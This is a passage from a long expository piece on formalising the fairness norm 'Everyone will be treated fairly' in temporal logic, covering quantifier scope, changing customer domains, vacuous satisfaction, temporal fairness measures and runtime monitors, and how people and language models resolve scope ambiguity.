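None of these entailments holds in reverse. Also, neither F ∀x T(x) nor ∀x G F T(x) entails the other. A bank that treats everyone fairly on day 1 and never again satisfies F ∀x T(x) but not ∀x G F T(x). A bank that forever alternates between treating only Ana fairly and treating only Ben fairly satisfies ∀x G F T(x) but not F ∀x T(x).

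Any string of Fs and Gs, however long and with ∀x anywhere in it, has one of these six meanings. For example, F G F T(x) is equivalent to G F T(x).

### What happens when the record ends

Like other liveness properties, ∀x G F T(x) can be judged true or false only once someone closes the record. If they close it after day 3, the result may not be what the author expects.

*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) gives a peer-review example in which every reviewer reaches a moment after which all of their submissions eventually get an evaluation. On a finite trace, F G φ and G F φ are both equivalent to "φ is true at the last moment", because there is no later moment at which φ could become true. The example therefore only requires that the submissions have their evaluations at the last moment.

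Ana and Ben's bank therefore fails both "again and again" readings, because it treats Ben unfairly on day 3, the last day. A bank that mistreats both of them on days 1 and 2 but treats both fairly on day 3 passes both readings. On closed records, the six meanings shrink to four, and each entails the next: everyone every day, everyone on the last day, everyone on some common day, and each person on some day. If an engineer chooses "again and again" as a moderately demanding standard and checks it against a closed record, only the last day affects the result.

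### When customers come and go

A real bank gains and loses customers, so "everyone" can cover different people on different days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with "A philosopher will be a king", for which it lists four readings:

- Someone who is now a philosopher will later be a king.
- Someone who exists now will at some later time be both at once.
- There will be someone who is a philosopher and who becomes a king after that.
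- There will be someone who is both at once.

The last two can be true because of a person who hasn't been born yet.

To separate the corresponding readings of the bank's norm, let x range over everyone the bank ever deals with, and let E(x) mean "x is present", which in this case means that x has an account. With E(x) in front of an arrow, the always-fair reading splits in two:

- **Customers at the start:** ∀x (E(x) → G T(x)). The bank always treats fairly everyone who has an account on day 1.
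- **Current customers:** G ∀x (E(x) → T(x)). On every day, the bank treats fairly everyone who has an account on that day.

Suppose Cara opens an account on day 2 and the bank treats her unfairly on day 3. This violates only the current-customers formula, because Cara wasn't a customer on day 1. Suppose instead that Ana closes her account on day 2, and on day 3 the bank misuses her stored record, perhaps by selling it. This violates only the formula for customers at the start, because Ana no longer has an account on day 3.

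An author who wants to protect both women might require both formulas, but that still leaves a gap. If Cara joins on day 2, leaves on day 3 and has her record sold on day 4, the bank has violated neither formula. She wasn't a customer on day 1, and she wasn't one when the bank sold the record. The formula that covers her corresponds to the philosopher who becomes a king later:

- **Once a customer:** G ∀x (E(x) → G T(x)). From the day anyone becomes a customer, the bank always treats that person fairly.

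This entails both narrower formulas. The formula ∀x G T(x), without E(x), is stronger still because it also covers people who never become customers, such as an applicant the bank turns down.

The two "from some day on" formulas also differ when newcomers keep arriving. Suppose a bank steadily gains customers and treats each one badly for the first month and well ever after. Then ∀x F G (E(x) → T(x)) is true, because each customer's bad month ends, but F G ∀x (E(x) → T(x)) is false, because some customer is always in a bad month.

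### The Barcan formulas

Logicians have studied the effect of arrivals and departures since the 1940s, under a name that comes from the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus. The future version of the Barcan formula is

∀x G φ(x) → G ∀x φ(x),

and its converse swaps the two sides. Whether they hold depends on what ∀x ranges over. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes eternalist quantification, over everyone who exists at any time, from presentist quantification, over those who exist at the time in question. "Every human is born after 1888" is true if "every human" covers only people alive now, and false if it covers everyone who has ever lived.

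With eternalist quantification, both formulas are valid, which is why ∀x and G could trade places for a fixed list. With presentist quantification, the condition E(x) is built into ∀x, so ∀x G T(x) protects the customers at the start, while G ∀x T(x) protects the current customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the Barcan formula is then valid exactly when the domain never grows, and its converse exactly when the domain never shrinks. Cara, the newcomer, is a counterexample to the Barcan formula, and Ana, the former customer, to its converse.

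A change in the bank's data-retention policy can therefore change what the norm requires, even if the formula stays the same. Suppose an engineer encodes the norm as G ∀x T(x), and the monitoring software takes each day's domain from the bank's customer table. If the bank deletes the rows of closed accounts, the norm stops covering Ana when she leaves, but if it keeps them, the domain never shrinks and she remains covered.

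Using one constant domain and writing E(x) wherever presence matters is safer, and nothing is lost. The encyclopedia's mechanical translation replaces every "∀x …" with "∀x (E(x) → …)" and every "∃x …" with "∃x (E(x) ∧ …)". Artale and colleagues call the constant domain the most general choice because the other kinds reduce to it.

The choice of domain can also affect whether a program can compare readings. Artale and colleagues show that a program can always determine whether one formula entails another if both have only a single variable, as all the formulas so far do, although the worst cases need enormous amounts of memory. Adding definite descriptions, which are phrases like "the safety officer", changes this. According to *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (2025), no algorithm can decide validity on finite traces for one single-variable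 logic with these descriptions if the domain is constant. If the domain can only grow, an algorithm exists, but its worst-case running time is beyond any practical limit.

### Fair whenever the bank decides

On most days, the bank probably has no dealings with Ben, and it isn't obvious whether T(Ben) is true on those days. If T(Ben) requires the bank to do something fair for Ben, G ∀x T(x) requires it to do something fair for every customer every day. If T(Ben) only requires that nothing unfair happens to Ben, a bank that ignores all its customers satisfies every formula so far.

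Most people who write such a norm presumably have particular occasions in mind, such as loan decisions. Let D(x) mean "the system makes a decision about x now". The norm is then

G ∀x (D(x) → T(x)).

On this reading, it matters less who is present. It protects newcomers, former customers and strangers, as long as the system makes a decision about them. But it doesn't protect Ana if the bank sells her record, unless selling it counts as a decision about her.

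It also has a loophole, because a system that never decides anything satisfies the norm forever. A conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so on a day without decisions, D(x) → T(x) is true of everyone. *Safety and Liveness Properties*, a set of slides from RWTH Aachen, notes more generally that doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property, which is why engineers combine safety properties with liveness properties.

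Computer scientists call this vacuous satisfaction. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, describe testing for it by replacing part of the formula with something as demanding as possible and checking whether the system still passes. If "false" replaces T(x), the bank's formula becomes G ∀x ¬D(x), or "the system never makes a decision about anyone". An idle system passes this too, so it passed the original formula without having to treat anyone fairly. They quote an earlier paper by Beer and colleagues, in whose experience about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

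Language models also write specifications that pass trivially. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems, and ran a model checker on the results. Under the default rules, 10.0% of the specifications counted as correct, but only 1.7% did when the system also had to leave its initial state and the property had to be shown to be non-trivial.

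Software can check for this problem. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, proposes a protocol for checking AI-generated designs and code. The protocol labels a requirement "vacuous" if its trigger can never occur, and withholds the highest verdict until it has found a case in which the trigger does occur. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) likewise defines a single trace as vacuous if the triggering condition never occurs in it.

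Such checks can miss selective inaction, which is more worrying for a norm about fairness. Suppose the system decides Ana's applications fairly and leaves Ben's unopened because of where he lives. The trigger occurs, since D(Ana) is sometimes true, and replacing T(x) with "false" now makes the formula false. It therefore passes both kinds of check, although it has done nothing for Ben. With a short, fixed list of customers, the engineer can expose the problem by writing the formula out once per person:

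G (D(Ana) → T(Ana)) ∧ G (D(Ben) → T(Ben)).

If "false" replaces only T(Ben), the formula stays true, which shows that Ben's half is vacuous.

Closing the loophole requires a duty to decide, such as G ∀x (Applies(x) → F D(x)), preferably with a deadline in place of the F. Without such a duty, the decision reading doesn't entail even the weakest of the six meanings, ∀x F T(x). The entailment holds if the system makes at least one decision about each person, because the decision reading requires that decision to be fair.

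### Treated by whom?

The sentence is in the passive and doesn't name whoever does the treating. That agent is still part of its meaning. Blom, de Groote and colleagues (2012), in *Implicit Arguments*, point out that "The vase was broken" is equivalent to "The vase was broken by someone or something". So T(x) contains a hidden ∃y. If T(y, x) means "y treats x fairly now", there are several places where the ∃y could go:

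- **Somebody or other each time:** G ∀x ∃y T(y, x). Every day, every customer gets fair treatment from someone.
- **A permanent agent for each customer:** ∀x ∃y G T(y, x). Every customer has someone who treats them fairly every day.
- **One agent for everyone:** ∃y G ∀x T(y, x). There is one agent who treats every customer fairly every day.

Here, for once, grammar helps. Blom and colleagues follow earlier work by Fodor and Fodor in holding that the quantifier over an unnamed agent must take narrow scope. "The door was not opened by someone" can mean that a particular person didn't open it, but "The door was not opened" can only mean that nobody did. By that rule, the bank's sentence has only the "somebody or other" reading. A bank that wants to give each customer a permanent adviser has to say so. (That reading is also harder for software, because its G applies to a formula with two free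 variables, which puts it outside the decidable fragments that Artale and colleagues study.)

Unfortunately, the one reading that grammar allows is a poor norm if an engineer encodes it literally. Suppose a chatbot answers Ben's questions fairly while a separate scoring system rejects his application because of his postcode. Somebody has treated Ben fairly, so ∃y T(y, Ben) is true. If y can be anyone at all, a rival bank's fair treatment of Ben makes it true as well. The author almost certainly means that everything of the bank's that deals with Ben must treat him fairly:

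G ∀x ∀y (Treats(y, x) → T(y, x)),

where y ranges over the bank's systems and staff.

The negative wording "No one will be treated unfairly" comes closer to this without naming an agent. The hidden agent is inside the scope of the negation, as in "The door was not opened", so the sentence means that nobody treats anybody unfairly. The scoring system's decision then violates the norm, whatever the chatbot does. But a bank that stops dealing with people altogether complies with the negative wording, whereas ∃y T(y, x) at least requires somebody to treat x fairly.

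### Counting the readings

Two formulas express different readings only if some trace makes one true and the other false. The number of readings therefore depends on which predicates and operators the formulas may use and which traces count as possible.

If "will" means F, the order of the two operators gives two readings, ∀x F T(x) and F ∀x T(x). Allowing "will" to mean "always" adds one more, because the two always-fair formulas are equivalent. "From some day on" adds one and "again and again" adds two, for a total of six. Adding E(x) splits the always-fair reading into four, depending on whether it covers everyone, anyone who has ever been a customer, customers at the start, or current customers. The other five readings split in similar ways. D(x) and the unnamed agent multiply the number of readings again.

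Facts about the system can reduce the number of distinct readings. If accounts never open or close and everyone the bank deals with has one, all four always-fair readings are equivalent. If every record closes on a fixed date, the six meanings become four. A linguist who thinks context determines whom "everyone" covers would also not count the differences due to E(x) as separate readings.

The table lists the readings that need only T(x), E(x) and D(x), for infinite traces and a finite, constant domain. The last column leaves out entailments that follow from others in the table.

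| Reading | Formula | In plain words | Directly entails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | ∀x G T(x), or G ∀x T(x) | The bank treats everyone fairly every day | From some day on; once a customer; whenever it decides |
| From some day on | F G ∀x T(x), or ∀x F G T(x) | After some day, the bank treats everyone fairly for good | Common days, again and again |
| Common days, again and again | G F ∀x T(x) | There is always another day on which the bank treats everyone fairly | One common day; separate days, again and again |
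| Separate days, again and again | ∀x G F T(x) | Each person always has another fair day coming, but perhaps not the same day as anyone else | Each on some day |
| One common day | F ∀x T(x) | On at least one day, the bank treats everyone fairly | Each on some day |
| Each on some day | ∀x F T(x) | Each person has at least one fair day | None of the others |
| Once a customer | G ∀x (E(x) → G T(x)) | The bank treats people fairly from the day they join, even after they leave | Customers at the start; current customers |
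| Customers at the start | ∀x (E(x) → G T(x)) | The bank always treats its day-1 customers fairly, even after they leave | None of the others |
| Current customers | G ∀x (E(x) → T(x)) | The bank treats people fairly for as long as they are customers | None of the others |
| Whenever it decides | G ∀x (D(x) → T(x)) | Whenever the system makes a decision about someone, it treats that person fairly | None of the others |

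## Is fairness judged at each moment or over a whole history?

Every formula in the table relies on T(x), which is supposed to be true or false of one person on one day. But if the bank refuses Ben a loan on Tuesday, whether that was fair may depend on what it decided about Ana, on how often it refuses people from Ben's district, or on how many loans Ben has already had. Whoever defines T(x) has to decide which of these matter, because the quantifiers and operators around it don't specify that.

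### Comparing people and comparing groups

A common idea of fairness is to treat like cases alike. This compares two people at a time, so it needs two quantifiers:

G ∀x ∀y ((Similar(x, y) ∧ D(x) ∧ D(y)) → (Approved(x) ↔ Approved(y))),

where ↔ means "if and only if". The formula compares only people whose applications the bank decides at the same moment. A bank that decides one application at a time therefore satisfies it whatever it does, and a useful version has to compare decisions made at different times. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, describe such a check: whether, in the last ten rounds, a bank gave a loan to one applicant and refused another from a different group with the same credit score. The length of the window matters. With an unlimited window, a bank that tightens its rules in a recession is unfair to everyone it refuses who would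 have got a loan the year before.

Other definitions compare groups. Henzinger and colleagues list several for lending:

- **Demographic parity:** the difference between the two groups' chances of getting a loan should be close to 0.
- **Disparate impact:** the ratio of those chances should be close to 1.
- **Equal opportunity:** the difference should be close to 0 among applicants who would repay.

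Suppose 100 people apply from a northern district and 100 from a southern one. Of these, 80 northern applicants and 40 southern applicants have a good credit score. Suppose also that exactly these 120 people would repay.

| Policy | Approval rate, north | Approval rate, south | Like cases alike? | Demographic parity? | Equal opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone with a good score | 80% | 40% | Yes | No | Yes |
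| Approve 60 people in each district, good scores first | 60% | 60% | No | Yes | No |

The policy with equal rates refuses 20 northerners with good scores and approves 20 southerners with poor ones. It still has perfect demographic parity, because parity only compares the two districts' approval rates. An engineer who encodes parity has replaced a requirement about every applicant with a comparison between two groups. So no definition of T(x) that looks only at how the bank treats x will make ∀x T(x) equivalent to demographic parity.

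### Four ways to assess a history

When a system distributes something over time, its fairness also depends on when we measure it. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) imagines sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 in total, but under the first, country B gets none for two months while people there fall ill.

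They describe the difference with a status function U, which takes the record so far and returns a number for each person or country, such as how many vaccines each has received. An aggregation function W turns those numbers into one score, for example 1 if they are all equal and 0 if not. If there are several assessments, an extended aggregation function W_ex combines the numbers from all of them, perhaps by taking the average or worst score.

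| Definition | When it assesses the totals |
|---|---|
| Long-term fairness | Only at the end |
| Periodic fairness | Every p steps |
| Anytime fairness | At every step |
| Bounded fairness | Whenever some condition is true, such as another million vaccines having arrived |

Researchers don't agree on what "long-term fairness" means. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), it means that the constraints hold at each step, which is closer to what Alamdari and colleagues call anytime fairness.

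### Taking turns

Suppose the bank gives out one subsidised loan a day, and over four days the loans go to Ana, Ben, Ana and Ben. The running totals are 1–0, 1–1, 2–1 and 2–2. Let Equal be true when the totals are the same, and call a record fair if Equal is true at every assessment. All four definitions then have the same form, G (assessment → Equal), and differ only in what counts as an assessment.

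| Definition | Totals it assesses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 2–2 | Fair |
| Periodic, every two days | 1–1, 2–2 | Fair |
| Periodic, every three days | 2–1 | Unfair |
| Anytime | 1–0, 1–1, 2–1, 2–2 | Unfair |
| Bounded, after every second loan | 1–1, 2–2 | Fair |

If the bank closes on day 3, the totals on day 4 are 2–1. The two-day check therefore fails, even though the bank is still taking turns and the check after every second loan passes.

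Strict equality at every moment is impossible here, because somebody has to get the first loan. Researchers who study fair division usually allow some inequality. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* (2026) requires envy-freeness up to one good at every step. Under this standard, Ben may envy Ana as long as the envy would disappear if she lost one item. Taking turns meets the standard, because nobody is ever more than one loan ahead. The order Ana, Ana, Ben, Ben, which follows the same pattern as the first vaccine plan, fails on day 2, when the totals are 2–0.

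Taking turns also puts Ana ahead on some days and Ben on none, a flaw that these checks miss. If the bank uses the order Ana, Ben, Ben, Ana instead, the totals are 1–0, 1–1, 1–2 and 2–2. Each day's gap is the same as under simple turn-taking, so any method that scores each day by its gap and then combines the days will give the two orders the same score. Alamdari and colleagues also define a measure that starts with the person. It subtracts the average total from Ana's total on each day, then adds up the differences. For Ana this gives ½ + 0 + ½ + 0 = 1 under simple turn-taking and ½ + 0 − ½ + 0 = 0 under the other order. The result therefore depends on whether we combine across people or across days first, much as it depended on the order of ∀x and F.

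A decision can be as unfair as possible today and still be the fairest available over the whole history. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over four semesters. The fairness score is 1 minus the ratio of the gap between their course counts to the total number of courses. The department now has three more courses to assign.

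| Assignment | Score for this semester | Score over the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 courses each | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| All 3 to the lecturer who has taught less | 0.00 | 0.87 |

If the department splits the work equally from now on, the gap of five courses never closes. In lending, judging each moment alone can even widen a gap. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites a simple model in which disparities between groups can grow when a lender applies demographic parity or equal opportunity at each step.

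### What the system has to remember

On day 3, the bank needs a record of who got the earlier loans to tell whether it is Ana's or Ben's turn. Alamdari and colleagues call this kind of fairness non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history and not only on the current state. The usual remedy is to add a memory to the state.

The memory needed to check fairness depends on how fairness is defined. To check that nobody is ever more than one loan ahead, a program only has to remember whether Ana is ahead, Ben is ahead, they are level, or somebody has already broken the rule. To check that the totals are equal at the end of a record of any length, it has to keep a count that has no upper limit. No LTL formula built only from "Ana receives a loan" and "Ben receives a loan" can express this requirement. An engineer can still write G (last → Equal), but another program has to do the counting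 and set Equal. Alamdari and colleagues prove more generally that finite memory is enough exactly when the status function has finitely many possible values and a finite automaton can compute the value for each history.

They also tested whether a program with such a memory could learn to act fairly. In one simulation, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers, each of whom is at the counter 80% of the time. A doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The reward at each step is the sum over customers of log(1 + doughnuts received so far), which rises more when the next doughnut goes to someone who has had few. In the other simulation, a bank makes loans over 40 steps to four applicants in two groups. It must earn a 10% profit margin, and it loses reward in proportion to the gap between the groups' loan totals.

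Their algorithm, FairQCM, learns from each real step and from imagined versions of it in which the memory held different totals. Over ten runs in each simulation, it scored higher on fairness than the alternatives, which included storing the full totals without the imagined steps and letting a neural network learn what to remember. All the methods met the bank's profit target. The experiments compare learning methods and don't test which definition of fairness is best. The lending score counts loans by group, so a bank that always ignored one member of each group could still get a perfect score.

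### Forgetting the past

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose to let old benefits fade. Each person's remembered total is

Z(today) = γ · Z(yesterday) + today's benefit,

where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only today counts, and if γ is 1, nothing fades. With γ = 0.9, a benefit loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps, and with γ = 0.99 in about 69. For any γ below 1 the remembered total can't exceed the largest daily benefit divided by 1 − γ, so the memory stays the same size however long the system runs.

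In the experiment, a program divides two goods at each step among ten agents, two of whom always have a high need. Without fading, the program learned to be fair when a run lasted up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than a program with no memory. With fading, it learned at every length. This is good evidence that ever-growing totals are hard to learn from, at least for the one learning algorithm tested. Forgetting may not be the only solution, though. Storing only how far each agent is ahead of the agent with the least might also keep the numbers small, as long as the program keeps those gaps small.

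Fading also changes the verdicts. With γ = 0.9, the remembered totals for Ana and Ben after four days of taking turns are about 1.63 and 1.81, so Ben is ahead although each has had two loans. Kumar and Yeoh also consider someone who joins late. If Ana gets a loan on each of ten days before Ben becomes a customer, a system with perfect memory gives Ben the next ten. With γ = 0.9, Ben overtakes Ana after five. Some authors would want neither outcome, because they think Ben had no claim to loans before joining. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research in which people forgive older wrongs more readily, but a bank's customers may not want the bank to decide how quickly it discounts past unfairness to them.

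### Watching for unfairness while a system runs

Suppose the bank tosses a fair coin each day to choose between Ana and Ben. Only 6 of the 16 possible four-day sequences end 2–2, so the outcome will usually be unequal even though the procedure has no bias. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, treat the outcomes so far and the biases that produce them as separate things to monitor.

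Averages over possible runs can also mislead. Henzinger and colleagues describe a system that picks one of two coins at random and then tosses only that one. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other lands tails 90% of the time. Heads and tails are equally likely across all runs, but each run is heavily lopsided. They therefore define fairness by the long-run frequencies in the run being monitored.

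Henzinger and colleagues build monitors that update after each event, giving a range for the true value of a measure, such as the gap in approval rates, and a level of confidence. "95% confidence at every moment" can mean that each moment's range has a 95% chance of containing the true value at that moment, or that there is a 95% chance that the ranges at all moments do. The second guarantee is stronger, and they build monitors for both.

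In a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, their monitor for demographic parity took 47 microseconds on average to update. But it would need about a trillion observations to reduce the margin of error from 1 to 0.1, mainly because the calculation has to assume that the hidden conditions change very slowly. If nothing is hidden from the monitor, their simpler error formula requires only about 740 applicants from each group for the same margin at 95% confidence. The method covers group fairness, and they leave monitors for individual fairness to separate work.

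Antonelli, Buda and colleagues (2026), in *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events*, extend LTL on finite traces with operators that count. Their example is an image generator that should produce three men and three women when somebody asks for six pictures of an engineer. If the first three pictures are all of men, the target is still within reach. If the first four are, it isn't. For four loans that should end 2–2, the operators can express the following:

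| Loans so far | Ana's share so far | Lowest share Ana can finish with | Can it still end 2–2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | ¼ | Yes |
| Ana, Ana | 1 | ½ | Yes |
| Ana, Ana, Ana | 1 | ¾ | No |

A monitor with these operators can raise an alarm on day 3 instead of waiting for the end, and it doesn't have to raise one on day 1. The logic can also express the probability that the next loan goes to Ana, given that the series meets its target. That probability is one in three after the first row and zero after the second.

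This approach requires fixing the number of loans in advance, which suits a batch of pictures better than a bank that keeps making loans. The frequencies are shares of all outcomes so far, so they don't directly give the approval rate within one district. Antonelli and colleagues report that in a closely related logic, if even weak operators for past frequency are combined with "eventually", no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula can be true.

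### What a better parse could reveal

A parser can detect some of these choices if the author stated them. "At the end of every quarter, everyone will have had an equal share" specifies when to assess fairness. "Everyone will be treated like other applicants in the same position" compares each person with others, so it needs ∀x ∀y. "Approval rates will be the same in every district" is about groups. A good parser might also flag that "fairly" often involves a comparison and that the bank's sentence doesn't specify one, which would at least prompt a question to the author.

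The rest depends on what the norm's author thinks fairness is. Two people can agree about the grammar of "Everyone will be treated fairly" and still disagree about which of the two lending policies is fair. Grammar also can't determine which applicants are similar, how far ahead Ana may get, or how quickly an old loan stops counting. Alamdari and colleagues call the definition of fairness an open-ended design choice with normative and political implications. An author who settles the timing by requiring equal shares at the end of the fourth month has also decided that country B may wait two months for its first vaccines.

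## Which reading do people and language models take when scope is ambiguous?

An ambiguous norm does no harm if its readers interpret it as its author intended. When an engineer has a language model translate the norm, the result also depends on which reading the model takes.

### Surface and inverse scope

A reading has surface scope if the quantifiers and negations take scope in the order they appear in the sentence, and inverse scope if a later one takes scope over an earlier one. For "Every agent can prevent a breach", the surface reading is that each agent can prevent some breach, which may differ between agents, and the inverse reading is that there is one breach they can all prevent. For "All agents will not see customer data", the surface reading is that none will, and the inverse reading is that not all will.

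People generally find surface scope easier. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, summarise evidence that children acquire it earlier and that native speakers process it faster. Word order sometimes rules out the other reading. "Many celebrities didn't respect John" can mean that many of them lacked respect for him, or that it isn't true that many respected him. But according to É. Kiss and Pafel, "John didn't respect many celebrities" can only have the surface reading, that it isn't true that he respected many.

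The choice of quantifier also affects which readings are available. "Every senator on a key congressional committee voted for the amendment" can be about the members of one particular committee, or about every senator who sits on any key committee. With "each" or "all" in place of "every", É. Kiss and Pafel find only the reading about one committee. These are linguists' own judgements, and other speakers may not share them.

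The rest of the sentence can determine which reading people take. In a 1973 experiment by the linguist Guy Carden, everyone preferred "not all" for "All the boys didn't arrive, did they?" and everyone took "All the boys didn't leave until midnight" to mean that none left before then. Plausibility also helps people choose a reading. "A kid climbed every tree" could easily be about one kid, but "A doctor lives in every city" can hardly be about one doctor. Speakers can also signal the reading with stress and pauses, which a written norm doesn't have.

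### "Every vote doesn't count"

Sentences that combine "every" or "all" with "not" are an exception to the preference for surface scope. Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility guides interpretation*, cite two earlier counts. In one, 28 of 30 spontaneous uses of "every … not" meant "not all". In the other, a linguist judged that of 469 uses of "all … not" in a collection of British texts, 54% meant "not all", 17% meant "none", and the rest had a collective reading.

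Attali and colleagues studied how ordinary listeners interpret such sentences. They searched transcripts of American radio and television from 1990 to 2012, about 95 million words, and found 390 examples of "every … not". Online participants read each one with the three sentences before it and the one after it, then moved a slider between a "none" paraphrase and a "not all" paraphrase.

| | Nearest quarter to "none" | Middle half | Nearest quarter to "not all" |
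|---|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements | 29% | 18% | 53% |
| Average judgement of each sentence | 12% | 50% | 38% |

Most participants had a definite opinion, but half of the sentences had an average rating near the middle, largely because participants disagreed. Some sentences were clear. When the head of a firm in the World Trade Center said after the September 11 attacks that "everyone that was in the office isn't there anymore", participants understood that nobody was. They took "everybody in the world is not on-line" to mean that some people weren't. They disagreed about a man's complaint that everything he had heard a politician say "has not been … good".

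The listener's existing beliefs explain some of this variation. In one transcript, a caller tells Disney's Michael Eisner that "everything has moved to California", and Eisner replies that "everything has not moved to California". Nobody in the conversation thinks nothing has moved, so "not all" is the natural reading. In 59 of the 390 cases, somebody had just stated the positive version, as the caller did here, and in 50 of those (85%) the average judgement was closer to "not all".

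Most contexts are less explicit. To measure the expectations they create, Attali and colleagues showed new participants only the text before each sentence and asked how likely the positive claim was to be true of a random person or thing. Sentences with higher ratings drew slightly more "not all" judgements. On the slider, where 0 is "none" and 1 is "not all", raising the expectation from 50% to 73% moved the predicted position from about 0.64 to 0.65. So an engineer who knew what listeners expected would still often mispredict how they understood a particular sentence.

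### A listener who assumes the speaker is right

Attali and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a listener. In the model, a speaker has three marbles, each red or blue, and says "Every marble isn't red." The listener starts with no preference between the readings and has to work out which one the speaker intended and how many marbles are red.

The model first considers how useful the sentence would be to the speaker, whose only alternative is to say nothing. A hearer who knew that the sentence meant "none" would guess the right number of red marbles with certainty. If it meant "not all", the hearer would have three numbers to choose from, so the chance would be 1/3. If the speaker said nothing, it would be 1/4. Speaking takes effort, which the model represents by dividing the sentence's score by e, about 2.72. The speaker then chooses between speaking and silence in proportion to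 their scores:

- **None:** 0.37 for speaking against 0.25 for silence, so the speaker uses the sentence 60% of the time when it is true.
- **Not all:** 0.12 against 0.25, so the speaker uses it 33% of the time when it is true.

The listener multiplies each of these by the probability that the reading is true. If each marble has an even chance of being red, the probability of no red marbles is 0.125 and the probability that not all are red is 0.875. The two products are about 0.07 and 0.29, so the listener is 79% confident in "not all". With other expectations about the marbles, the same calculation gives different results:

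| Chance that each marble is red | Probability that none are red | Probability that not all are red | Listener's confidence in "not all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.729 | 0.999 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.875 | 79% |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.271 | 99% |

The "none" reading is more informative, which favors it. But when red marbles are common enough, it is so unlikely to be true that the listener stops considering it.

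In a further experiment, 47 people rated paraphrases of sentences about marbles without context. They strongly endorsed the inverse reading of "Every marble isn't red", endorsed it less for "No marble isn't red", and mostly rejected it for "Some marble isn't red". An extended version of the model predicted this order but overestimated support for the inverse reading with "no" and "some". It matched the ratings closely after the researchers adjusted two of its settings by hand, but this is weaker evidence because they had already seen the ratings.

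### "Each element" in jury instructions

A jury may convict only if the prosecution has proved every element of the crime. Randall's *Getting To Meaning* presents experiments from Northeastern University's LingLawLab on whether "each element" makes jurors check the elements one at a time instead of judging the case as a whole. These two approaches resemble distributive and collective readings.

In the pilot study's scenario, a man who plans to molest a boy persuades him to come to his apartment, but a police officer arrests the man before they go anywhere. One of the three elements of the crime is that the child moved a substantial distance, so the jury should acquit. Of 15 participants whose instructions contained "each element", 2 convicted. When Randall asked the same people what they would have decided without those words, 8 said they would have convicted. But the participants were friends,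 relatives and colleagues, and people may be poor at guessing what verdict they would have reached.

Three follow-up studies compared separate groups. The table gives the share who answered "guilty", or "yes" in the gymnastics study.

| Scenario | With "each element" | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping, with participants who matched the US census | 24% of 38 | 25% of 32 |
| An unspecified crime with three elements | 11% of 71 | 22% of 69 |
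| A gymnastics competition with three parts | 0% of 36 | 22% of 37 |

The effect disappeared in the kidnapping case, and the gap for the unspecified crime could be due to chance. Only the gymnastics result is strong for groups of this size. "Each" may well help people apply a condition to every member separately, but a drafter can't rely on it, especially when the subject is upsetting.

### "All users' data will not be shared"

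Suppose a company's privacy policy contains this sentence, and let S(x) mean "the company shares x's data now". The two main readings are:

- **None:** ∀x G ¬S(x). The company never shares any user's data.
- **Not all:** ¬∀x F S(x). There is at least one user whose data the company never shares.

A company that sells the data of 999 of its 1,000 users still complies with the "not all" formula. There is also a collective reading, on which the company promises not to hand over the complete dataset but could still sell most of it.

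Word order favours "none", while the counts for "all … not" favour "not all". The rest of the sentence could decide which reading people take. "All users' data will not be shared until they consent" resembles Carden's sentence about midnight, so people would probably hear "none". "All users' data will not be shared, only that of users who opt in" can only mean "not all". Without either ending, most readers of a privacy policy would presumably still hear "none", because a promise not to share at least one user's data is of little use. The experiments on "every … not" don't test this, since their examples come from radio and television conversations, where people mostly describe things and argue about them.

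The author could also leave out "all". *FOL-Proof* (2026) presents a system for checking translations into logic and examines 42 sentences of the form "As are not B". The system accepted a "not all" formula for each of them because its grammar allows that reading, but the benchmark's answer was "none", which is also how people normally understand such sentences. Adding "all" for emphasis therefore makes the promise easier to misread than "Users' data will not be shared".

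Specialists don't agree on a default either. *Logical Computational Linguistics* (2026) treats "not every" as the dominant reading of "every man doesn't walk". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) gives "Every man didn't win" only the formula ∀x (Man(x) → ¬W(x)), which means no man won. An engineer who grades a translator against one convention will mark the other reading as a mistake.

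### What language models do by default

In 2023, language models tended to commit to one reading. Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, asked seven models to translate sentences such as "every cow saw a dog" into logic. The prompt showed how to translate the parts of such a sentence but contained no example of the ambiguity. For quantifier scope, no model ever had both readings among its five most probable answers. GPT-3.5 almost always gave the surface reading, which allows a different dog for each cow.

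Their human annotators also leaned towards surface scope, but less uniformly. Across four types of ambiguity, the three annotators were unanimous on 42 sentences and split on 38. People's confidence varied with the words in the sentence, whereas the comparison model gave nearly every scope sentence the same extreme probability.

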